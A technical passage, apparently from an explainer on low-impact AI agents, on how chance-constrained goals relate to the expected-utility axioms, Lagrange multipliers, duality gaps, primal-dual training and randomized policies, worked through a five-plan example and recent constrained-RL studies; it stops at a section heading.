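Arzac also reports a result by Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, that shows what form the trade-off must take. If an investor ranks risky assets by expected wealth and the probability of ruin alone, and obeys the axioms, the ranking must follow

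expected wealth + c × probability of ruin,

where c is a constant, which Arzac takes to be negative. Mixing two assets averages both quantities, and expected utility must average along with them, so only a linear formula will do. The corresponding utility of an outcome is the investor's wealth, minus a fixed penalty if wealth falls below the level needed for survival.

By the same reasoning, an expected-utility maximizer that looks only at s and I, and values both success and low impact, must rank policies by

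λs − I

for some positive number λ, the amount of expected impact it will accept per unit of success probability. No λ reproduces the reversal above. To prefer Thorough to Light, the agent needs 0.08λ > 4, so λ must be greater than 50. To prefer Light once free success is mixed in, it needs 0.04λ < 2, so λ must be less than 50. For one fixed set of plans, some λ may well lead to the same choice as the constraint, but the agent would need a different λ for other sets.

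Arzac's second objection is that the constraint can select a portfolio that no value of c would favor. He gives an example with two risky assets and three candidate portfolios. The first has a ruin probability of 0.35 and an expected wealth of 0.89, the second 0.55 and 0.97, and the third 0.75 and 1.12. An investor who allows a ruin probability of up to 0.6 chooses the second. A coin toss between the first and third would have the same ruin probability as the second, 0.55, but a higher expected wealth of 1.005. Since the formula is linear, at least one of the first and third must score higher than the second for any value of c, even if the investor can't choose by coin toss.

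Medium is in the same position. A lottery that gives Thorough with probability 3/4 and Light with probability 1/4 has the same s as Medium, 0.96, but an expected impact of 4 instead of 4.5. So no expected-utility maximizer of this kind would choose Medium from the table, even though it is optimal under the constrained goal at p = 0.95.

Later critics of chance constraints reached similar conclusions. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares the method with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of corrective action after a shortfall, and calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Bordley and Pollock (2008) warn that the method can mislead engineers designing products under uncertainty, and offer an alternative that uses utility functions implicitly. Engineers often find utility functions hard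 to specify, which is one reason they like thresholds.

### Constrained goals and the reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, the same question arises about the *reward hypothesis*. This hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. They prove that if the reward may depend only on the latest step, the hypothesis holds for a goal exactly when the goal satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, which concerns how preferences between two futures change when the same step comes before both.

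Constrained MDPs already violate one of the first four axioms. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent acts twice, going left (L) or right (R) each time, so the possible histories are LL, LR, RL and RR. It must maximize one expected reward while keeping a second at zero or above. An even chance of RL and RR meets this constraint and LL does not, so the agent prefers the even chance to LL. Mixing each option evenly with RR makes both meet the constraint, but the mixture containing LL earns more of the first reward, so the preference reverses. RR has the same role here as free success, because it exceeds the requirement by enough to make up for LL's shortfall.

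The example applies directly to low-impact goals, since a success probability can be written as an expected total reward. Bowling and colleagues also cite Csaba Szepesvári, who showed in 2020 that a constrained MDP cannot generally be solved by combining its rewards into one and treating it as an ordinary MDP. They conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal, though one could equally conclude that this notion is too narrow.

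### The cap on the outcome breaks only continuity

The original lexicographic goal, which caps the value of each outcome and ranks policies by s first and I second, satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks the differences between their success probabilities and between their impacts, but cannot reverse them. The lottery with the higher s therefore still ranks higher after mixing, and if the two are tied on s, they stay tied and the one with less impact still ranks higher.

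Continuity fails, as it does for the constrained goal. When the agent compares Thorough with a mixture of free success and Nothing, it prefers the mixture if the mixture's success probability is at least 0.98 and Thorough otherwise, so again it is never indifferent.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the mathematician Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem on expected utility without the continuity axiom. A ranking of gambles satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be given a list of numbers so that the ranking matches a lexicographic comparison of the gambles' probability-weighted average lists. A single number per outcome is enough exactly when the ranking also satisfies continuity.

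For the outcome-capped goal, two numbers per outcome are enough. The first is 1 if the task gets done and 0 otherwise, and the second is minus the outcome's impact. Their averages are s and −I, so Thorough gets (0.98, −5) and Drastic gets (0.999, −100). Drastic wins because its first average is higher. The preferences don't fully determine the second number. For example, adding 10 to it whenever the task gets done would change no choice, because the second average matters only when the success probabilities are equal. Adding any nonzero multiple of the second number to the first would mean that success probability no longer took strict priority over impact.

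*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes an alternative: a single utility function whose values come from a number system that extends the real numbers. If that system includes infinitely small numbers, an outcome's utility could be 1 for a finished task minus an infinitely small multiple of the outcome's impact.

Neither device can express the constrained goal. The goal can be written as the pair (min(s, p), −I), but this is not one of Hausner's lists. The agent applies the cap after averaging, so min(s, p) is not the average of any score given to outcomes. Every ranking of Hausner's kind satisfies independence and the constrained goal violates it, so no list of utilities works, however long it is. Rewriting the outcome-capped goal as a chance constraint therefore gives up an axiom that the original goal satisfied, but it leads the agent to choose Medium from the table instead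 of Drastic.

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery that is certain to avoid it. Together with independence and continuity among the safe lotteries, this implies that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability of safety and breaks ties by the expected utility of the safe outcomes. In one of their examples, an agent gives up a high reward because the route to it is less safe, but goes for the reward from a different starting point where both directions are equally safe.

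Treating failure at the task as the terrible outcome would give a goal close to the outcome-capped one. But the theorem gives every terrible outcome the same utility, so the agent would ignore the impact of failed runs. To count that impact, a designer needs the more general form of Hausner's theorem, with a separate impact for each outcome.

Shakerinava and colleagues also compare three ways to plan a path to a target when the direct route crosses an unsafe region. A lexicographic planner that minimizes risk first goes around the region. A planner that adds a weighted penalty for risk to the path's length takes a shorter route, partly through the region. A planner with a limit on risk may take either route, depending on the limit, and goes around if the limit is zero. A zero limit corresponds to p = 1, the case where the capped ranking satisfies independence. They acknowledge that lexicographic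 goals suit only objectives that cannot be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### Two meanings of "representable"

Borch observed that no utility function represents a fixed chance constraint, and by "utility function" he meant one whose average ranks the lotteries. In a weaker sense, a utility function only gives each lottery as a whole a real number, with higher numbers for better lotteries. Borch's earlier paper separates the two senses while constructing a utility function for an insurer. He first assumes that every distribution of profits is equivalent to one sure amount of money, which gives each distribution a number. Any increasing function of that number would serve equally well until he adds a version of independence, which requires the number to be an average of utilities attached to single outcomes.

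In the weaker sense, the constrained goal often has a utility function. For example, give each policy the value

V = 1/(1 + I) if s ≥ p,
V = s − p if s < p.

Every policy that meets the threshold gets a positive value, which is higher if the policy has less impact. The others get negative values, which are higher if the policy is more likely to succeed. At p = 0.95, Medium gets about 0.18, Thorough 0.17, Drastic 0.01, Light −0.05 and Nothing −0.95. An agent that maximizes V makes the choices that the chance constraint requires, and if no policy reaches p, it chooses the one most likely to succeed.

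But V is not an expected utility. If it were, an even mixture of Free success and Light would have the average of their values. Free success has a value of 1, and the average is 0.475, but the mixture has the pair (0.95, 0.5) and a value of about 0.67. The agent therefore can't score outcomes one at a time and add up the results, because the value of any part of its policy depends on the success probability of the whole policy.

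V also differs from the capped ranking when two policies have the same success probability below p. V ignores their impact, whereas the capped ranking prefers the one with less impact. With only five plans, a utility function can still represent the capped ranking, because any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can be numbered from worst to best. With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticizes finance textbooks for claiming that they do, and gives lexicographic orders as the counterexample.

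The economist Gerard Debreu found the missing condition in the 1950s. There must be a countable set of options, meaning one that can be put in a numbered list, such that whenever the agent prefers X to Y, some option in the set is at least as good as Y and no better than X. Lecture notes from Columbia University prove a simpler version by first assigning a utility to each option on the list. Every other option then gets the smallest utility that is at least as high as that of every listed option it equals or beats.

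The capped ranking fails Debreu's condition as soon as the agent can mix the five plans freely. For every s between 0 and 0.90, some mixture of Nothing and Light succeeds with probability s, and so does some mixture of Nothing and Drastic. The agent prefers the mixture with Light because its expected impact is lower. At s = 0.45, it is 0.5, compared with about 45 for the mixture with Drastic. A utility function would therefore have to leave a gap between the numbers it gives the two mixtures. Both numbers for a higher s would also have to be above both numbers for a lower s, so the gaps for different values of s could not overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of s, so no such function exists.

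The obstacle matters little in practice because it affects only ties between policies whose success probabilities are exactly equal and below the threshold. A designer who doesn't mind how the agent breaks those ties can use V. The outcome-capped goal has the same problem over the whole range of s, including where the agent would normally operate. So the constrained goal is easier to represent in the weaker sense than the goal it replaces, even though it violates more of the axioms.

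Mandler shows that any preference can be written as a lexicographic ordering of yes-or-no criteria. For the constrained goal, a natural first criterion is whether s reaches p. A goal can therefore always be written as a ranking, and the restriction comes from requiring its score to be an average over outcomes.

### Is independence worth keeping?

Not everyone accepts that a reasonable agent must satisfy independence. Bowling and colleagues note that the axiom once made people skeptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. The best-known objection is an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, which Borch (1965), in *The Economics of Uncertainty VI*, presents with these numbers:

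| Prospect | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Most people prefer A to B, since they would rather have a certain million than risk getting nothing. Most also prefer D to C. However, C and D are just A and B with an 89% chance of a million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. For an expected-utility maximizer, preferring A to B requires

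0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and preferring D to C requires the opposite.

In 1952, leading economists gave inconsistent answers when Allais put such questions to them. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the main defenders of expected utility, also chose A and D at first. When someone pointed out the contradiction, he changed his second choice to C and felt that he had corrected an error. Others kept their original choices. Borch doubted that the example reveals much about economic behavior, because few people have practice gambling for millions. A person who chose the certain million would probably invest most of it, exchanging A for something more like B.

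In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take the objection more seriously. They argue that a designer who writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey the axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, and completeness excludes values that cannot be compared with each other. Abel et al. recommend being open to other ways of describing goals, and mention constraints as one option.

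Continuity has critics too. Borch mentions a Walter Scott character who is willing to toss a coin for "a coronet or a coffin", and remarks that we can't assume everyone would play such a game, even if the probabilities were suitably adjusted. He thought the objection did not affect insurance, where every outcome is a sum of money. It has more force for an agent whose possible impacts include deaths. But the constrained goal violates continuity by giving strict priority to the task, so the agent would accept a catastrophe to avoid falling slightly short of p.

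The Allais example gives the constrained goal only limited support. People who choose A accept a lower expected payoff to remove the last percentage point of risk, whereas an agent with p = 0.95 places no value on removing it. The example shows people violating independence in one way, which doesn't make it reasonable to violate it in another. Violations can also leave an agent open to exploitation when it chooses in stages.

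A better defense of the agent's switch from Thorough to Light is that some requirements apply to the overall success rate. A water company that must meet demand on 95% of days can reasonably accept a less reliable pump if a spring supplies the town for half the year. Similarly, a designer who wants 95% success overall should accept the switch. But a designer who wants the agent to be 95% sure of success whenever the task is up to it should reject the switch, because the neighbor's help on heads doesn't make the agent more likely to fill the cauldron on tails.

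## How does a Lagrange multiplier turn the constraint into a weight?

A Lagrange multiplier turns the chance constraint into a weight on success probability, measured in units of impact. The agent then minimizes impact minus the weighted success probability. If some plan exceeds the required success probability and the agent can randomize between plans, there is a weight for which the least-impact policy that satisfies the constraint also minimizes this difference. But that weight depends on the available plans, so a designer can't fix it in advance as part of the goal. Even with the right weight, the agent may be indifferent between several policies, some of which don't meet the constraint.

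### From a constraint to a price

A designer can drop the constraint s(π) ≥ p from the chance-constrained program and instead charge the agent λ units of impact for each unit of success probability below p, and credit it at the same rate for any excess. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = I(π) + λ(p − s(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Because λp is the same for every policy, minimizing L is the same as maximizing λs − I. An expected-utility maximizer can rank policies this way, so the Lagrangian replaces the constrained goal with one that a utility function can express.

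Let g(λ) be the lowest value of L that any policy attains at a given λ. A policy that meets the threshold has p − s ≤ 0, so its L is no greater than its impact. Therefore, for every λ, g(λ) is at most the least impact of any policy that meets the threshold. The *dual problem* is to find the λ with the highest g(λ), which gives the tightest lower bound. The difference between this bound and the least impact is the *duality gap*.

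Every policy that a positive weight selects also solves some chance-constrained program. If a policy maximizes λs − I, no policy that is at least as likely to succeed can have less impact, because it would score higher. The selected policy therefore has the least impact of any policy that meets a threshold equal to its own success probability. Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) proves this for any objective, any set of options and any finite number of constraints. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because every solution it finds is correct. However, the method may not find a solution for the threshold that the designer wanted.

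### The multiplier for the five plans

With p = 0.95, each plan's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. Here are the lines and their values at three weights:

| Plan | L | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95λ | 19 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Light | 1 + 0.05λ | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Medium | 4.5 − 0.01λ | 4.3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Thorough | 5 − 0.03λ | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Drastic | 100 − 0.049λ | 99.0 | 97.6 | 95.1 |

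The agent takes the plan with the lowest value in the column. It does nothing until λ reaches about 1.1, takes Light from there to 50, Thorough from 50 to 5,000, and Drastic beyond that. The lowest value rises with λ as long as the agent's choice falls short of the threshold, and falls once its choice exceeds the threshold. It peaks at λ = 50, where Light and Thorough tie:

50 × 0.90 − 1 = 50 × 0.98 − 5 = 44.

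The multiplier is therefore 50, and the dual value is 50 × 0.95 − 44 = 3.5. Any smaller weight leads to Light or less, and any larger one to Thorough or more.

Medium is the lowest-impact single plan that meets the threshold, with an impact of 4.5, so the duality gap is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. An agent that can randomize closes the gap by choosing Thorough with probability 5/8 and Light with probability 3/8, which gives a success probability of exactly 0.95 and an expected impact of 3.5.

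For such an agent, the multiplier is also the rate at which the least achievable impact rises with the threshold p. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to that impact.

### Plans that no weight selects

No weight selects Medium, because the weight would have to be above 3.5/0.06, or about 58, for Medium to beat Light, and below 0.5/0.02 = 25 for it to beat Thorough. On a plot of impact against success probability, the *frontier* shows the lowest expected impact the agent can achieve at each success probability. If the agent can randomize, the frontier between Light and Thorough is a straight line, and Medium lies half a unit of impact above it. Arzac notes that the expected-utility formula for investors is a Lagrangian of Everett's kind, although Everett wanted to recover solutions like Medium and Arzac wanted to exclude them.

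An agent limited to single plans may have many options like Medium. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which a weight can find only the two extremes. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls as x rises, the best choice is the x at which sin x = ε. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimize

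cos x + c sin x.

If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is far below the limit and cos x is as large as it can be. No value of c gives the right answer, because the curve of attainable trade-offs is concave.

Designers may have to accept frontiers of this kind because they often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divide and Conquer* that weighted sums may miss some of the best trade-offs when policies are deterministic. Their algorithm finds the missing ones by solving a series of constrained problems.

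A different kind of penalty does select Medium. Suppose the designer charges for a shortfall but gives no credit for an excess, so that the agent minimizes

I + c × max(0, p − s).

With any c above 70, Medium has the lowest total, at exactly 4.5. Thorough's total is 5, and Light's is more than 1 + 0.05 × 70 = 4.5. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties but exempt classical methods that penalize only violations. However, this penalty applies the cap after averaging, as min(s, p) does, so an agent that uses it no longer maximizes an expected utility.

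### Why a success probability is easy to constrain

The success probability is an expected total reward, so in a Markov decision process it is a linear function of how often each state and action occurs. Let x(z, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state z during one attempt at the task. If i(z, a) is the average impact of that step, and r(z, a) is the probability that the step completes the task, then

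I = Σ x(z, a) i(z, a) and s = Σ x(z, a) r(z, a),

where the sums run over all states and actions. The frequencies x must be nonnegative, and they must fit together. The number of times the agent acts in a state has to equal the number of times it starts there plus the number of times it arrives from elsewhere. These conditions are linear too, so minimizing I subject to s ≥ p is a *linear program*, a type of problem for which efficient methods exist.

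In *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) describe how to turn a solution back into a policy. In each state, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to its frequency, x(z, a). They also warn that the program needs so many constraints that it is hard to solve even for fairly small problems. The standard theory discounts later rewards, so a late success would count for less than an early one. If every attempt ends after a limited number of steps, the designer can drop the discount to get a true success probability.

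For the five plans, the unknowns are the probabilities of choosing each plan. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, set up the same program for any finite list of options. Standard methods for solving it also produce the multipliers, which are called dual prices. Brooks and Geoffrion remark that if randomizing is acceptable, the planner should have written the problem this way from the start.

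Chance constraints in general are harder because the planner's decision can affect a probability nonlinearly. In Arzac's example, the second portfolio is a blend of two-thirds the first portfolio and one-third the third. Its expected wealth is the weighted average of theirs, but its probability of ruin is 0.55, while the weighted average of their probabilities is about 0.48. The two figures differ because blending investments changes which events lead to ruin. Choosing one of the two portfolios at random, with the same weights, would give exactly the average probability.

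The low-impact agent's problem stays linear only because both quantities are averages over outcomes. If the designer instead wanted a 95% probability that total impact stays below 10, the state would have to include the impact so far, which could make the program much larger. Armstrong and Levinstein's billion-fact measure is not an average, so it would not fit into a linear program of this form.

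### When the duality gap is zero

*Strong duality* means that the duality gap is zero, so the best lower bound equals the least impact that satisfies the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for constrained MDPs when rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin (*Slater's condition*). Thorough meets Slater's condition at p = 0.95, since its success probability is 0.98. The agent must also be free to use any policy, including randomized ones.

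The proof that the duality gap is zero works with how often each state-action pair occurs under a policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities state by state doesn't generally average their results. Given the best policies for two different thresholds, some third policy has frequencies halfway between theirs, so its success probability and expected impact are also halfway between. The frontier therefore never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, this implies that the gap is zero.

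Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), use a bound that in the terms used here becomes

λ ≤ (impact of a policy that exceeds p − least impact allowed by p) / (amount by which that policy exceeds p).

For Thorough, this gives (5 − 3.5)/0.03 = 50, which equals the multiplier. If p is 0.999, no policy exceeds it, so the bound no longer applies. The gap is still zero, but every λ of at least 5,000 solves the dual problem.

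A multiplier and a policy that solve the two problems must also satisfy *complementary slackness*:

λ(p − s) = 0.

If the multiplier is zero, the threshold doesn't increase the impact, because the policy with the least impact already meets it. If the multiplier is positive, the best policy succeeds with probability exactly p, so it has no safety margin.

Brooks and Geoffrion show that this condition is also sufficient. If a policy is best at some weight, meets the threshold and satisfies complementary slackness, it solves the constrained problem. They add that suitable weights often do not exist in practice, usually because the options are discrete. At p = 0.95, no plan passes the test, because none of the five has a success probability of exactly 0.95, and the best plan at a weight of zero is Nothing, which misses the threshold. At p = 0.98, Thorough passes with any weight from 50 to 5,000.

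Real agents can't represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that if a neural network or other approximation can come within ε of any policy, the loss is at most proportional to ε. The bound grows with the multiplier, so approximation errors can matter more where raising the chance of success adds a lot of impact. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies used in practice can't approximate every policy this closely, because the network typically outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If such a network couldn't represent the mixture of Light and Thorough, some gap would remain.

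### The multiplier belongs to the situation

The multiplier is the slope of the frontier at p, so it changes whenever the frontier does. Without Thorough in the table, the frontier would run from Light to Medium, and the multiplier would rise from 50 to about 58, even though the goal and the threshold would be the same.

The dependence is easier to see if the agent can vary its effort continuously. Suppose that an impact of I gives it a success probability of

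s = 1 − exp(−kI),

where k is larger for easier tasks. Each further unit of impact then removes the same fraction of the remaining risk of failure. Reaching p takes an impact of ln(1/(1 − p))/k, and the slope at that point is

λ = 1/(k(1 − p)).

At p = 0.95, this gives the following values:

| k | Least impact | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 200 |

The same instruction, "be 95% sure of success", corresponds to weights that differ by a factor of a hundred. If the designer fixed λ at 20, the agent would stop at a success probability of 0.5 when k = 0.1 and 0.995 when k = 10. The multiplier also depends on the threshold and the units of impact. For k = 1, raising p to 0.99 increases λ to 100. Measuring impact in units a tenth of the size makes λ ten times larger but leaves p unchanged.

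The multiplier also depends on whether the threshold applies to each situation or to the overall success rate. Suppose the three values of k are equally likely and the agent can see which one it faces. If it must reach 0.95 in each case, it needs a separate multiplier for each, and its impact averages 11.1. If only the average success probability must reach 0.95, it needs a single multiplier of 74, and its average impact falls to 8.3. But it then succeeds 99.9% of the time on the easy task and only 86.5% on the hard one. Training usually constrains the average, so a model can satisfy the constraint while often failing on difficult tasks.

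### How an agent can learn the multiplier

Nobody needs to know the multiplier in advance, because an algorithm can adjust it during training. *Primal-dual* methods alternate between two steps. The algorithm first improves the policy at the current weight, treating λs − I as an ordinary reward. It then estimates how often the policy succeeds and updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(p − s)).

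The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. If the policy succeeds less often than required, λ rises and the next policy puts more emphasis on the task. If it succeeds more often than required, λ falls and the emphasis shifts toward low impact. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

Paternain and colleagues tested this method on a simulated grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach its goal. The shortest route uses an unsafe bridge, which a constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when the algorithm found the exact best policy for each weight, and shrank more slowly when the algorithm made only one approximate policy improvement per step. In both cases the agent learned to take the longer, safe route. With a very coarse description of the grid, the agent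 could not learn a successful policy.

If no policy reaches the threshold, λ keeps growing. With p = 0.9995, it would eventually pass 5,000, and from then on the agent would take Drastic, just as it does under the capped ranking, rather than the moderate compromise a designer might expect. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Grontas and colleagues present a method that detects impossible constraints and computes a policy that violates them as little as possible.

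### The right weight can still give the wrong policy

Light, Thorough and every mixture of them tie at λ = 50, so the weight alone doesn't determine which one the agent should choose. Only the mixture with a success probability of exactly 0.95 solves the constrained problem. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of treating a constrained MDP as an ordinary one with the right weight.

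Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses at random with equal probabilities, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her, so she should also choose with equal probabilities, which is the only strategy he can't exploit. Similarly, the agent needs a policy against which no change in the multiplier would do better. If the multiplier is positive, that policy must succeed with probability exactly p.

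A learning algorithm may never settle on such a policy. Take the five plans with p = 0.95, a step size of 100 and a starting weight of 50.5. The agent chooses Thorough, which exceeds the threshold by 0.03, so λ falls by 3 to 47.5. It then chooses Light, which falls short by 0.05, so λ rises by 5 to 52.5. The weight cycles through eight values between 47.5 and 54.5. In each cycle, the agent takes Thorough five times and Light three times. Its average success probability is 0.95 and its average impact is 3.5, which is the optimum, but its latest plan is always either Light or Thorough. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 50, but the agent still alternates between the two plans.

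Standard guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only the average of this sequence. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that to use them, a user would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random each time. That takes a lot of memory, and the chosen policy may badly violate the constraint. In practice, people deploy the final policy, which lacks the guarantee and may still be oscillating. For a low-impact agent, the moment training stops could determine whether it succeeds 90% or 98% of the time.

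Szepesvári blames the relative speed of the two updates. Nearly all papers that use different speeds let the policy adapt quickly and the multiplier slowly. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, Szepesvári shows that this makes the policy jump between its extremes, while swapping the speeds makes it converge, though slowly and with oscillations.

More recent methods change the objective so that the tie disappears. Ding and colleagues add a term that rewards randomness in the policy and another that keeps the multiplier from growing. They prove that the latest policy gets close to the optimum within a number of steps that grows roughly as the sixth power of the accuracy required. They believe this was the first such result for methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed. A second method in the same paper extrapolates from previous updates and converges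 faster, at a rate that depends on the problem. Training with a slightly stricter constraint can also ensure that the latest policy satisfies the original one.

Lu and colleagues use the *augmented Lagrangian*, a classical technique that adds a penalty proportional to the square of the constraint violation. At λ = 50, all mixtures of Light and Thorough have the same ordinary Lagrangian, 3.5, but the squared term is smallest at s = 0.95, which steers the algorithm toward that mixture. They prove that the final policy converges when the agent can represent each state separately, and for one simple class of approximate policies. For complex neural networks they offer experiments, in which the method performed about as well as heavily engineered alternatives on simulated control tasks.

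### Constraints and fixed penalties in training AI models

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers of deep learning models should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their experiments, a model had to sort examples into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 hit the target. The other five were so small that the multiplier didn't grow fast enough.

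At the target, the model with the learned multiplier classified 84% of examples correctly. The model trained with the penalty that came closest to the target classified 74% correctly. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty between two of the weights they tried. But each attempt requires a full training run. In a second experiment, which limited a network to half its parameters, finding an acceptable penalty took seven runs. Adjusting a multiplier slowed a single run by only about 2% to 5%.

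They also concede that penalties may be more natural for preferences with no clear threshold, and that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data. The first concession matters for low-impact agents because few designers could explain why p should be 0.95 rather than 0.94.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested constraints that look more like a success probability. An attempt scores 1 on a constraint if the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is a rate of misbehavior. They trained a 3-billion-parameter driving model to make progress and drive comfortably while meeting three requirements, each with a target of 99%: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping to the correct direction.

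On a benchmark of difficult real driving scenes, the model scored 0.774 out of 1 with learned multipliers and between 0.445 and 0.623 with fixed weights. It had scored 0.651 before this stage of training, so fixed weights made it worse. However, even with learned multipliers, the model stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of these scenes and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%, both well below 99%.

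How the algorithm combines the goals also affects whether a multiplier works as intended. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and rescales their scores by how much those scores vary. If it adds the weighted scores for all the goals before rescaling, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other goal. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each goal's scores separately before combining them.

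In another of their experiments, language models solved school mathematics problems. The objective was to keep solutions short, with correct answers and proper formatting as constraints, which resembles doing a task well enough and then minimizing impact. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the constrained method was correct 88.7% of the time and used 257 tokens (short pieces of text) on average. A competing method that combined the goals without constraints used 127 tokens but was correct 76.8% of the time. Girgis and colleagues use the correctness threshold to stop the model from sacrificing correctness for brevity, and they stress that correctness above the threshold still has value.

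Robotics researchers have adopted learned multipliers for similar reasons. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that follow verbal instructions, uses one because a fixed penalty makes the balance between reward and safety depend on a hand-chosen weight. In language-model training, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the multiplier rose while the model's harmfulness score exceeded the limit and fell afterward. The researchers compared several limits and chose 1.495 because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. They still set the trade-off by hand, but through a limit on harmfulness, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

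## Why may the best policy need to randomize?

The threshold p applies to the agent's overall success probability, and often no single plan succeeds with probability exactly p. The agent can reach p exactly by tossing a biased coin to choose between a plan that falls short of p and one that exceeds it, and this can have less expected impact than any single plan that meets the threshold. With one constraint, it never needs to mix more than two plans. But a policy with low expected impact can still have a high probability of a drastic act. Forbidding randomization raises the expected impact, makes the best policy much harder to compute, and does not always prevent the drastic act.

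### Mixing two plans

Suppose the agent takes Thorough with probability q and Light otherwise. Its success probability is 0.90 + 0.08q and its expected impact is 1 + 4q. The success probability reaches p = 0.95 when q = 0.625, which gives an expected impact of 3.5, compared with 4.5 for Medium.

No other mixture does better, because 3.5 is also the dual value. Mixing neighboring plans on the frontier in the same way gives the best mixture at other thresholds:

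| Threshold p | Best single plan | Impact | Best mixture | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Medium | 4.5 | 62.5% Thorough, 37.5% Light | 3.5 |
| 0.97 | Thorough | 5 | 87.5% Thorough, 12.5% Light | 4.5 |
| 0.98 | Thorough | 5 | Thorough alone | 5 |
| 0.981 | Drastic | 100 | 5.3% Drastic, 94.7% Thorough | 10 |
| 0.99 | Drastic | 100 | 52.6% Drastic, 47.4% Thorough | 55 |

At p = 0.98 the agent doesn't need to randomize, because Thorough lies on the frontier and meets the threshold exactly. Randomizing helps most just above 0.98, where an agent limited to single plans has to switch entirely from Thorough to Drastic, while an agent that can randomize raises its probability of taking Drastic gradually as p increases.

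An expected-utility maximizer never needs to randomize. The value of a mixture of plans is the average of the plans' values, so at least one of the plans is as good as the mixture. Under the constrained goal, the mixture of Light and Thorough is better than either plan alone, which again violates independence.

The older goal, which caps the outcome and ranks policies by s and then I, satisfies independence, so it doesn't require randomizing either. Main and Randour (2025) prove this for Markov decision processes in general in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*. If an agent ranks policies lexicographically by several expected totals that are finite under every policy, for any randomized policy there is a deterministic one at least as good. The need to randomize arises only when the designer caps the probability instead of the outcome.

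Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who wants to arrive on time and keep the average journey short. The commuter can cycle or take the train, which a strike may delay. No deterministic policy gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes more than 90% of the time while keeping the average journey under 27 minutes. The commuter can achieve both by choosing at random between two policies: always taking the train, and trying the train twice before switching to the bicycle.

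### A two-state example

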